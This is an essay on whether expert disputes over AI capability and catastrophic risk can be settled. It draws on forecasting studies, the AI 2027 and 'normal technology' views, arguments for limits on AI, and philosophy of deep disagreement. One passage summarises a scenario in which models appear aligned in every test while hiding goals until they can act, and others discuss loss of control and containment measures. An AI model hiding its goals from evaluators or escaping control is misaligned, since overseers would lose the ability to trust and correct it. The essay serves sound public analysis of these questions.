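# Can disputes about the limits and dangers of AI be resolved when they rest on worldview?

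## The disputes and what resolving one would mean

People who have studied artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree, sometimes widely, about how capable it can become and how dangerous it will be. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven people, the "sceptics" and the "concerned", who read the same background material in April and May 2023 and argued over it with each other for eight weeks. At the end, the median probability they gave that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned.

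They define an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt. The concerned group consisted of specialists, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody has such a record for questions about 2100, so we cannot use the label to decide whom to believe.

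Some philosophers would suspect that the gap survived because the disagreement is "deep", meaning that the parties share no way to settle it. It could also be an ordinary disagreement about evidence, or a dispute over words and over what causes what. The answer depends a good deal on which dispute one has in mind, because people often treat two disputes as one.

### Capability and danger

One dispute is about capability, or what AI systems will be able to do and how soon. The other is about danger, or whether systems with those abilities would do great harm. A single probability of catastrophe combines the answers to both. Suppose two people, ignoring harm from weaker systems, both put that probability at 1%. One thinks there is only a 2% chance that very advanced AI will ever exist, but a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. The other is certain it will exist and thinks the chance of catastrophe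 is then 1%. They give the same overall probability but disagree about both capability and danger. The 50% and the second person's 1% are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability a person gives to one thing on the assumption that another has happened.

Real positions also separate the question of AI's limits from the question of its dangers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but deny that loss of control follows. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. Capable systems first acquire power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and powerful systems then escape control. People who expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can block the first step, and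 they put their hopes in alignment, the effort to train AI systems to behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first step with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can reach. But they also make claims about limits. They call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and they named a few tasks, including forecasting elections, on which they expected AI to do little better than trained people.

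People can also agree about AI's capability and have opposite attitudes to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics both picture superintelligence overcoming every obstacle in society. The executives look forward to a century of progress in a few years, while the critics want to slow the technology down.

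A person can expect little of AI and still fear it. For instance, a system far from superhuman in general might still do enormous damage by helping someone design a biological weapon.

### Two worldviews

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent statement of the view that AI is approaching superintelligence. It predicts that superhuman AI will change the world within a decade by more than the Industrial Revolution did, mainly because AI will speed up AI research. In its dated scenario, an invented company called OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help, and by January 2027 they improve three times as fast. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. They are dangerous because developers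 can train a model towards a written list of goals and rules, but cannot set its goals directly or look inside to check them. A model that has absorbed the rules may behave in every test just like one that is hiding other goals until it can act on them. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave 2027 more probability than any other single year, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

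Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations learning to use them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades, because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe before engineers could scale up the next. They think benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to influence the outcome. They expect change to take decades,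 and a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In September 2025, in a guide for readers of their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they stressed that their view doesn't depend on AI capabilities ceasing to improve. They also noted that a reader can accept their economic argument, that adoption will be slow, without accepting their safety argument, that people can control AI even if alignment remains unsolved.

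Both camps restated their positions on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, had given only even odds that it would happen before 2029. Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly but still held that human and organisational change would set the pace. The forecast dates had moved considerably, but each camp's causal account had barely changed.

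Each of these is a worldview: a set of assumptions, vocabulary, trusted methods and readings of evidence that support one another. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word themselves, and their guide has a good example of how differing worldviews complicate a dispute. The *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios only makes sense to someone who already holds the other worldview, because in theirs the outcome depends on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. They also think the two worldviews are hard to combine, and they expect that if their own is wrong, it is wrong as a whole.

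That last claim deserves some caution because it comes from one of the parties, and closely linked beliefs can still overlap with the other side's. Later in 2025, members of both teams wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and found that they agreed on a surprising amount. Much of the agreement concerns "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. So each side can describe what the world would look like if the other were right, which is more than the talk of rival worldviews might lead one to expect.

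### What would change someone's mind

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the matter in dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She considers a question about the next few years and thinks a "yes" has a 20% chance. If the answer is yes, her estimate falls to 6.2%. If it is no, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes", and the figures have to fit together like this:

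P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

25% ≈ 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%

The vertical bar means "given that". Her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, average to her present one. So she cannot coherently expect a crux to move her estimate in only one direction, because if she did, she should already have changed it.

Opponents in a dispute often have different cruxes. For Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a central question is whether AI will achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this in their original essay. They think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie in the world it has to work in, and that better technical design does not remove them. They concede, in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology guide,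 that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. A question is a double crux when its answer would change both parties' views.

### Four senses of "resolved"

People who say that a dispute like this can or cannot be resolved may mean any of four outcomes, and one can be possible when another is not.

The most demanding kind of resolution is *shared belief*, in which both sides come to hold the same belief, or nearly the same probability, for good reasons. This rules out people who converge because they are tired, outnumbered or polite. It also rules out splitting the difference. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which treats every doubling as a step of the same size, is about 1.5%. Neither side's reasons favour one of these compromises over the other.

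Both sides might also withdraw their answers and agree that nobody yet knows enough to give one, which we can call *shared suspension*. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this about the far future. They say they do not know what follows the world they describe, and compare trying to predict it to predicting computers at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027* calls its own task impossible, and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go, but concludes that a concrete guess is still worth making. Admitting uncertainty is therefore not the same as suspending judgement, since a forecaster who spreads her probability over thirty years still has a forecast. Even if both sides did suspend judgement, governments would still have to decide how to act, because waiting for better evidence is also a policy.

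With an *agreed test*, the parties keep their beliefs for now but accept, before they know the result, a procedure or observation that will decide between them. The joint Asterisk essay ends with a request for metrics that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives. The parties must agree on what a result would show, even if they expect the same one. Both teams expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) within a few years. But Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such scores reveal little about whether AI can do the corresponding job, while *AI 2027* treats some of them as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The parties must also be able to tell afterwards whether the event happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily recognise "AGI" once somebody had built it.

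*Common action* means that both sides accept the same policy while still disagreeing about why it is needed, or how badly. The two teams together endorsed independent audits of AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a rule against giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor rank this kind of common ground above agreement in belief. One of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise went further, saying "there should be no difference in the policy response" whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die is 1% or 25%.

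That is surely right for some policies and wrong for others. Suppose a measure costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk, and that the catastrophe would be a loss of size L. If one simply weighs expected costs against expected benefits, the measure is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is greater than c / (r × L). If that threshold is 0.01%, the median sceptic and the median concerned participant should both support the measure, but if it is 5%, only the concerned participant should. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute r itself, because they do not grant that drastic measures reduce the risk at all. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, policies built on fear of superintelligence will make matters much worse. Common action is therefore easiest on low-cost precautions and breaks down on high-cost ones, where it matters most who is right.

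## Four kinds of claim that AI has a limit

A sceptic who could show that AI will never acquire dangerous abilities would not need to argue about costly precautions. Such claims are common, but they are hard to compare because the same words can describe different limits. Someone who says that AI will never run a large company might mean that no computer could do it, or only that today's language models can't. She might also mean that nothing could do it much better than good managers already do, or that an AI would first need decades of practice in real companies. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not count against the others.

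### Limits in principle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill is not a matter of following rules. The rule "keep a safe distance", for example, helps only a driver who can already tell when it applies and what distance is safe on this road in this weather. Further rules for deciding that would need interpreting too. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people, so they simply see what matters. AI researchers at the time were building programs from explicit facts and rules, and he was largely right about how limited those programs would be.

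The obvious reply is that neural networks don't need the rules, because they learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of very many connections. Dreyfus discussed them in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, and granted that they avoid the regress. But he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared their needs and had something like their body. Language models have made that hard to maintain for most of what people do with words. They have no bodies and still pick up a great deal of common sense, presumably because people with bodies wrote the text. His argument is stronger for physical skills, but there it rules out only machines that lack the right kind of body and upbringing, so it is less of a limit in principle than it first appears. A robot without anything like human needs that could cook a meal in a stranger's kitchen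 would be evidence against it.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), and later the physicist Roger Penrose in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one after another. For any formal system F strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose suppose that a machine matches a mathematician, and let F be the system whose theorems are everything the machine can prove. They argue that the mathematician can see that G is true but the machine can't prove it, so the machine does not match her.

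Hilary Putnam had already identified the weak step in 1960. The mathematician can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, she would have to know that F is consistent, and it is unclear how she could know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. No mathematical feat by a machine would refute Lucas and Penrose. A proof that an AI writes in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, lies inside a formal system by construction, and they always allowed for that. But nearly everything human mathematicians have proved could go into such a system as well, so even if the argument worked, the limit it set on AI would be too high to reassure anybody.

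Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody can engineer the equivalent of a human mind, because the brain is too complex to model. A computer can run only computable mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a brain and body that keep changing their own make-up in response to changing surroundings, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics has no adequate models of such systems. The best reply is that a machine can match what a system does without modelling how the system does it. For example, chess programs beat grandmasters though they contain nothing like a grandmaster's brain.

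Landgrebe and Smith thought open-ended conversation differed from chess because people draw on an unlimited range of contexts when they talk. Because their argument is about conversation, it can be partly checked against evidence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no wish to exaggerate what AI can do, wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that language models can arguably pass the test, though they only weakly meet the expectations behind it. Someone could still say that the models have not mastered conversation, but would then have to define mastery as something the other person in the conversation may not notice.

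The most recent impossibility argument takes the form of a proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer in very favourable conditions. She can freely sample examples of human behaviour in different situations and use any learning method she likes. She has to find a program, below a given size, that behaves like a human in new situations slightly more often than chance. They show that any efficient way of doing this could also be used to efficiently solve a known NP-hard problem, which is to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, and that the time needed to solve them grows extremely fast as they get larger. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody will get human-like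 AI by learning from human data, and that any systems engineers produce in the near future are at best "decoys".

Michael Guerzhoy answered within months, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024). The proof relies on an assumption about how the pairs of situation and behaviour are distributed, for which he finds no justification. Roughly, the proof shows that no method can cope with every possible distribution, including ones designed to encode hard puzzles. Human behaviour is one distribution, and presumably a highly structured one. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it. They would also have to account for each learning system's built-in bias towards some patterns, which might suit human behaviour well.

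I find it hard to see how the proof survives this, 

a neutral reader might say, since the same reasoning would seem to show that no machine can learn to recognise cats. One only has to replace "human-like" with "labels photographs of cats correctly" and leave the distribution open in the same way. But nothing an AI does could refute the theorem itself, which concerns how difficulty grows with size, and its defenders can class any apparent success as another decoy. Objections to it have to come from mathematics.

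### Limits of a method

Few people who build AI systems today worry about Gödel. Those who expect a limit are usually thinking of language models, which developers train mainly to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. The best-known doubter is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded a company, AMI Labs, to try a different approach. His core claim, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), is that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

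LeCun has often supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. Text would then be a very limited source of knowledge about how the world behaves. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). AMI's "world models" are meant to do both by predicting a simplified version of how a situation will develop, without the details nobody could predict.

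He also gave examples that one can check. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of the same visit, reports his point that robots still can't do a task without training for it. He also pointed out that there are still no "level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could, although any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

LeCun argued earlier, in talks he gave in 2023, that a language model's errors accumulate. The model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n pieces is still correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the model cannot notice a mistake and go back.

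In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the volunteer communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, LeCun's formula would put the chance of a proof without one at about one in 36 million. The formula's prediction fails here because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

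LeCun can accept this. He thinks prediction works well in mathematics and programming because the sequences there are predictable, but that most of the world isn't like that. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that current AI replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are large enough to narrow his claim. If a language model can find something new in mathematics, then an inability to go beyond its training data can't be a general feature of the method. The limit can only apply to particular fields, especially those without a tool like Lean to detect the model's errors.

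The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, argues that the result falls short of AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls it truly amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. He argues that the models would not have needed him if AGI had arrived. This is a fair point about AGI, but it is little evidence of where the models will stop improving, since they could need less and less help. Marcus has also argued for years that neural networks should be combined with symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules. Lean is such a system, so he could count the proof as support for this approach.

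Claims that a method has a limit are hard to test mainly because developers combine the method with others. They no longer rely on next-word prediction alone, but also train language models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers and give them tools. People can therefore count a success either as a victory for language models or as proof that they needed something else. Such a claim becomes testable once the person making it specifies what the system may include and what it must do. If a robot controlled by a scaled-up language model learned an unfamiliar household job as quickly as a teenager, LeCun would be wrong by his own standard. If a robot using AMI's world models learned it first, with far less data, he would have a good case, although that would still not show that language models never could.

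People can also claim that AI has a limit by changing the standard it has to meet. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede propose that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, which they think the machine proofs have not done. That may well be what mathematicians should want, but no definition of "proof" can limit a machine's ability to establish that a theorem is true.

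### Limits set by the task

No amount of intelligence would let someone predict the toss of a fair coin better than half the time. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that some domains people care about have similar limits, including predicting what a human brain will do. Narayanan and Kapoor make the bolder claim that trained people are already close to the limit on many important tasks.

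In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "irreducible error" for the error that remains because the outcome being predicted is partly random. AI far surpassed people at chess because chess rewards vast amounts of fast calculation, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the trained people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

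Forecasting lets us say exactly what irreducible error is. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has probability q on all the available information, and the forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

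The first term on the right depends only on the event, and the second only on how far her forecast is from q. If q is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and nobody using the same information can expect a lower score. One who says 0.6 expects 0.21 + 0.1² = 0.22. One who says 0.5, which takes no knowledge, expects 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25.

So a perfect forecaster would beat a moderately good one by only 0.01 on average on a question like this, and luck has a much larger effect on any single question. It would take about 340 independent questions of the same kind for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. A close contest over a few dozen elections would not settle the matter.

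Better information also lowers the floor. Suppose a new kind of poll divides these events into two equally common groups, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but someone who sees the poll can expect a score of (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, which is below the old floor. "Available information" therefore has to be defined carefully. If an AI can read ten thousand local newspapers and a human team can't, we have to decide whether the newspapers were available to both.

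*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts that forecasting has some irreducible error but finds no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that exceptional people keep surpassing earlier records, and that better methods let their successors surpass them. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010 and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. It also argues that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where survival didn't depend on making the most accurate forecasts possible, so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had brought people right up to the limit.

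Kapoor and Narayanan answer in their AI as Normal Technology guide that this objection assumes a biological idea of human ability, which they had explicitly rejected. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do vastly more because they have better knowledge and tools, including AI. They also think the irreducible error can change, since better polling lowers it. They claim that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so a well-trained team with modest tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

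Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the savanna argument does not refute their view. They never thought the brain alone set the limit, so it doesn't matter to their view that evolution did not optimise the brain for forecasting. The historical argument is harder to dismiss, because pundits, superforecasters and teams all had tools, and each still left room for improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan correctly say that such progress is central to their own view, but that doesn't explain why the progress should stop helping AI more than it helps people.

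The prediction would also be safe and uninteresting if the human team could use the best AI forecaster, because the team could always copy the AI's answer and need never do worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's original wording allowed only "simple automated tools", which makes for a real contest. Another test comes from chess, where they concede that a person on a human and AI team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Forecasting would have turned out like chess if human adjustments to the AI's probabilities no longer improved the forecasts of the best mixed teams.

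Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% in sports and 6% for film revenues. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks this may mean that forecasters were already near the limit. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep matches unpredictable. In the sports data, the markets did 0.04 Brier points better than a forecast of 50% for everything. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13 points.

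He then makes three guesses at how good an AI could become, each assuming that its lead over the best people will resemble an earlier advance. He bases one on the step from simple models to markets, another on the step from ordinary superforecasters to an elite team, and the most generous on the lead of machines over people in chess. When a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the three imagined AIs would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits that these calculations are rough. But even Alexander, who puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, expects only a gain of this modest size. The two sides are closer on forecasting than their general statements about superintelligence suggest. AI forecasters have since come close to the best people, which both sides could have expected.

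Persuasion is harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor object to experiments in which people only report what they believe or donate a £20 bonus to charity, because the participants have little or nothing to lose. An experiment that met their standard would have to persuade people to do themselves serious harm, and no ethics committee would approve it.

### Limits set by the world

Even if a system has no ceiling in principle and a task leaves plenty of room for improvement, the system may be unable to improve without slow experience of the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,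 a treatment for sepsis, so the developers' data in effect contained the answer. The developers learned this only when hospitals used the tool.

Much of what an AI would need to know is also not written down anywhere. Organisations rely on such knowledge, so a system may have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules limit how much it can carry from one to the next. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies won't let AI developers run those at whatever scale they like. Recursive self-improvement in a laboratory would supply none of this knowledge.

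LeCun uses the example of a teenager learning to drive to show what current AI lacks. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies with the same example, arguing that nothing in the world makes learning to drive slow, since some people are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. The AI Futures Project expects this data efficiency to improve like other AI skills, and sees no reason why it should stop at the human level. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which a sufficiently efficient learner might extract a good deal of social knowledge.

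This reply is strong when the difficulty is the number of examples, but weak when it is the length of each trial. Suppose a system needs 20 six-month rounds of real use to become reliable, which would take ten years. If it became ten times as data-efficient, it would need only two rounds and could be ready in a year. But no gain in efficiency would bring the time below six months unless the system could do without real use entirely. For a drug whose side effects appear after five years, the wait is five years unless somebody finds an earlier sign of them or a simulation good enough to trust.

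Much then depends on whether AI research needs slow feedback. The AI Futures Project thinks the limits are weakest here, because AI companies face little regulation and can use their newest models at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds some support. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would be catastrophic, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Researchers can tell almost immediately whether a change shortens a training run or speeds up a program, but not whether a new model will be useful in a hospital.

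Kapoor and Narayanan could accept rapid progress of that kind. They expect AI to do a gradually increasing share of AI research, and they claim a limit only on how quickly a better model can achieve things outside the laboratory. They don't say that the world will keep AI below some level forever. A high score on a medical exam would not be enough to refute their claim, but the claim would be hard to defend if systems that had improved themselves in a laboratory worked reliably in hospitals or law firms on first use, without a period of local correction, and did so in one field after another.

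### Which limits evidence can reach

Of the four kinds of claim, evidence can most directly test those about limits set by the task. For example, people and machines can forecast the same events and be scored within months, although the parties must first agree on which tools and information are allowed, and it may take hundreds of questions to show a difference in accuracy. The exception is the claim that AI can persuade people only so far against their own interests, because the decisive experiment would be unethical.

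Some claims are about the limits of a method, such as language modeling. Anyone can observe whether a robot learns a household job. If it does, it can still be unclear what to credit for the success, because the system may no longer be a language model in the sense critics had in mind. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a later model may succeed.

Claims that the world limits AI take longer to test. If real experience is slow to acquire, evidence that AI cannot do without it will also be slow to arrive. A few years of gradual adoption would fit both a permanent obstacle and a delay before rapid change. Early success across several unfamiliar fields would be much more informative.

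Claims that AI is limited in principle are the hardest to settle with evidence, though some are more testable than others. Dreyfus, and Landgrebe and Smith, predicted that machines without human lives would do certain things badly, and language models have already done some of them well. Lucas and Penrose, and van Rooij and colleagues, make almost no claims that a machine's behaviour could disprove, and the best objections to their arguments came from examining a premise.

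## The case that these disagreements are too deep for argument

Examining a premise can settle a dispute only when both parties agree on what would count against it. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that the parties to some disputes have no such agreement, so argument cannot settle them. If he is right, and the dispute about AI is one of them, another eight weeks of discussion between sceptics and concerned experts would help no more than the first eight did.

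### What arguing requires

Fogelin begins with two people disagreeing about which way to drive on their errands. The driver says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His passenger tells him to leave the supermarket until last instead, or the ice cream will melt. He objects that the traffic that way is terrible at this time of day, and she replies that it is Saturday. Each remark counts as a reason only because both of them know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither mentions this.

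People who argue also need shared ways of settling a disagreement. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up in the official record book. The book may be wrong, and a fan can show that it is. But Fogelin thinks that if someone asked why anybody should trust record books at all, we would dismiss the question rather than try to answer it.

According to Fogelin, people can argue only against a background of shared beliefs, preferences and procedures. To argue is to offer grounds that the other person ought to find compelling, and she can find them compelling only if she accepts them and accepts enough else to see that they support the conclusion. But some disagreements arise from a clash within that background, between what Fogelin calls framework propositions. The people in such a disagreement lack the shared background they need, so they cannot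 resolve it by arguing. Fogelin thinks they are no longer even really arguing, though they may go on using the language of argument.

Accusations of unreasonableness also lose their basis in a deep disagreement. Calling someone pig-headed means that he resists reasons that should convince him, by standards he accepts when he has less at stake. In a deep disagreement, both parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. A quarrel is not deep, however furious, if the parties could look up the answer or if it continues only because someone is being dense.

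Fogelin's best-known example is abortion. Opponents can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating, when its brain waves appear and when it could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred. They still disagree about whether the fetus has the moral status of a person, and neither biology nor a rule about how to treat persons can settle that question.

Fogelin doubts that bringing the hidden commitment into the open and debating it would help, though he admits that the idea sounds attractive. Someone may believe that a fetus is a person because she believes that a soul enters it at conception, and she may believe that as part of a religious tradition that rests on revelation and faith. Her belief belongs to a "whole system of mutually supporting propositions", along with models and styles of thinking and acting. An opponent who casts doubt on one of these beliefs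 achieves little while the others still support it.

Fogelin finds the same structure in the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never profited from it. Defenders reply that white Americans as a group wronged black Americans as a group, so the first group owes a debt to the second. Both sides could accept the same history and statistics and still disagree, because one assumes that only individuals can have moral claims and the other assumes that groups can have them too. Fogelin admits that he doesn't see how to decide between these assumptions.

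Fogelin didn't think that such disagreements were common, or that they ruined all conversation between the parties. For example, someone who thinks conservation is impious because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases. Fogelin also treats depth as a matter of degree, with argument becoming impossible to the extent that people lack a shared background. In *Revisiting Deep Disagreement* (2005), Turner and Wright separate his modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from his more radical claim that those disputes cannot be resolved by any rational means. The modest claim would be enough to explain why months of debate about AI achieved so little.

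### Hinges and first principles

Fogelin took much of this from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose last notes appeared in 1969 as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein thought that we can question some things only because we exempt others from doubt, much as a door can turn only because its hinges stay put. In one of his examples, a friend in New York says over the telephone that his young trees are in bud. The call convinces the listener about the trees, but it would be strange for him to add that it also convinced him that the Earth exists, because he took that for granted when he treated the call as evidence. A *hinge commitment* is a certainty of this kind, which a person takes for granted when giving and weighing reasons.

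On one account, a disagreement is deep when the parties' hinge commitments clash. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine explains how this account leads to pessimism about resolving such disagreements. If hinge commitments make reasonable belief and doubt possible, then nobody can reasonably believe or doubt the hinges themselves, and no reason could favour one party's hinges over the other's. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli 2018) reports a common argument for this: evidence for a hinge would have to be more certain than the hinge itself, and nothing is.

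Duncan Pritchard has developed the idea furthest. Lavorerio (2021) explains in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements* that Pritchard thinks everyone shares one underlying conviction, that they are not radically mistaken in their beliefs. Because people believe different things, this conviction commits them to different specific certainties, or hinges. Pritchard is less pessimistic than Fogelin, because he thinks a person's hinges can shift once enough of their ordinary beliefs have changed. But he agrees that no one can dislodge a hinge by arguing against it directly.

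Michael Lynch traces the clash to people's principles about how to find things out. In his example, Cain and Abel argue about the age of the Earth. Abel says it is 7,000 years old. When Cain brings up the fossil record, Abel concedes that inference from fossils sometimes works, but says that the Holy Book is the best source on the distant past and overrides any other. Lynch calls a principle like Abel's *fundamental* if nobody can show it to be true without relying on the source it recommends.

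Suppose Cain asks why he should trust scripture. If Abel says that God revealed it, Cain will ask how he knows, and Abel will have to cite scripture. If Abel says instead that archaeologists have confirmed many of its stories, he is relying on the historical record, and Cain can ask why Abel ignores that record when it contradicts scripture. Abel can therefore defend his principle only by assuming it or by appealing to a source he doesn't consistently accept. Cain has a similar difficulty. If he says that inference from physical evidence has worked well in the past, he is inferring from evidence about the past. Neither can show the other he is right without using a principle the other rejects, though it doesn't follow that they are equally likely to be right.

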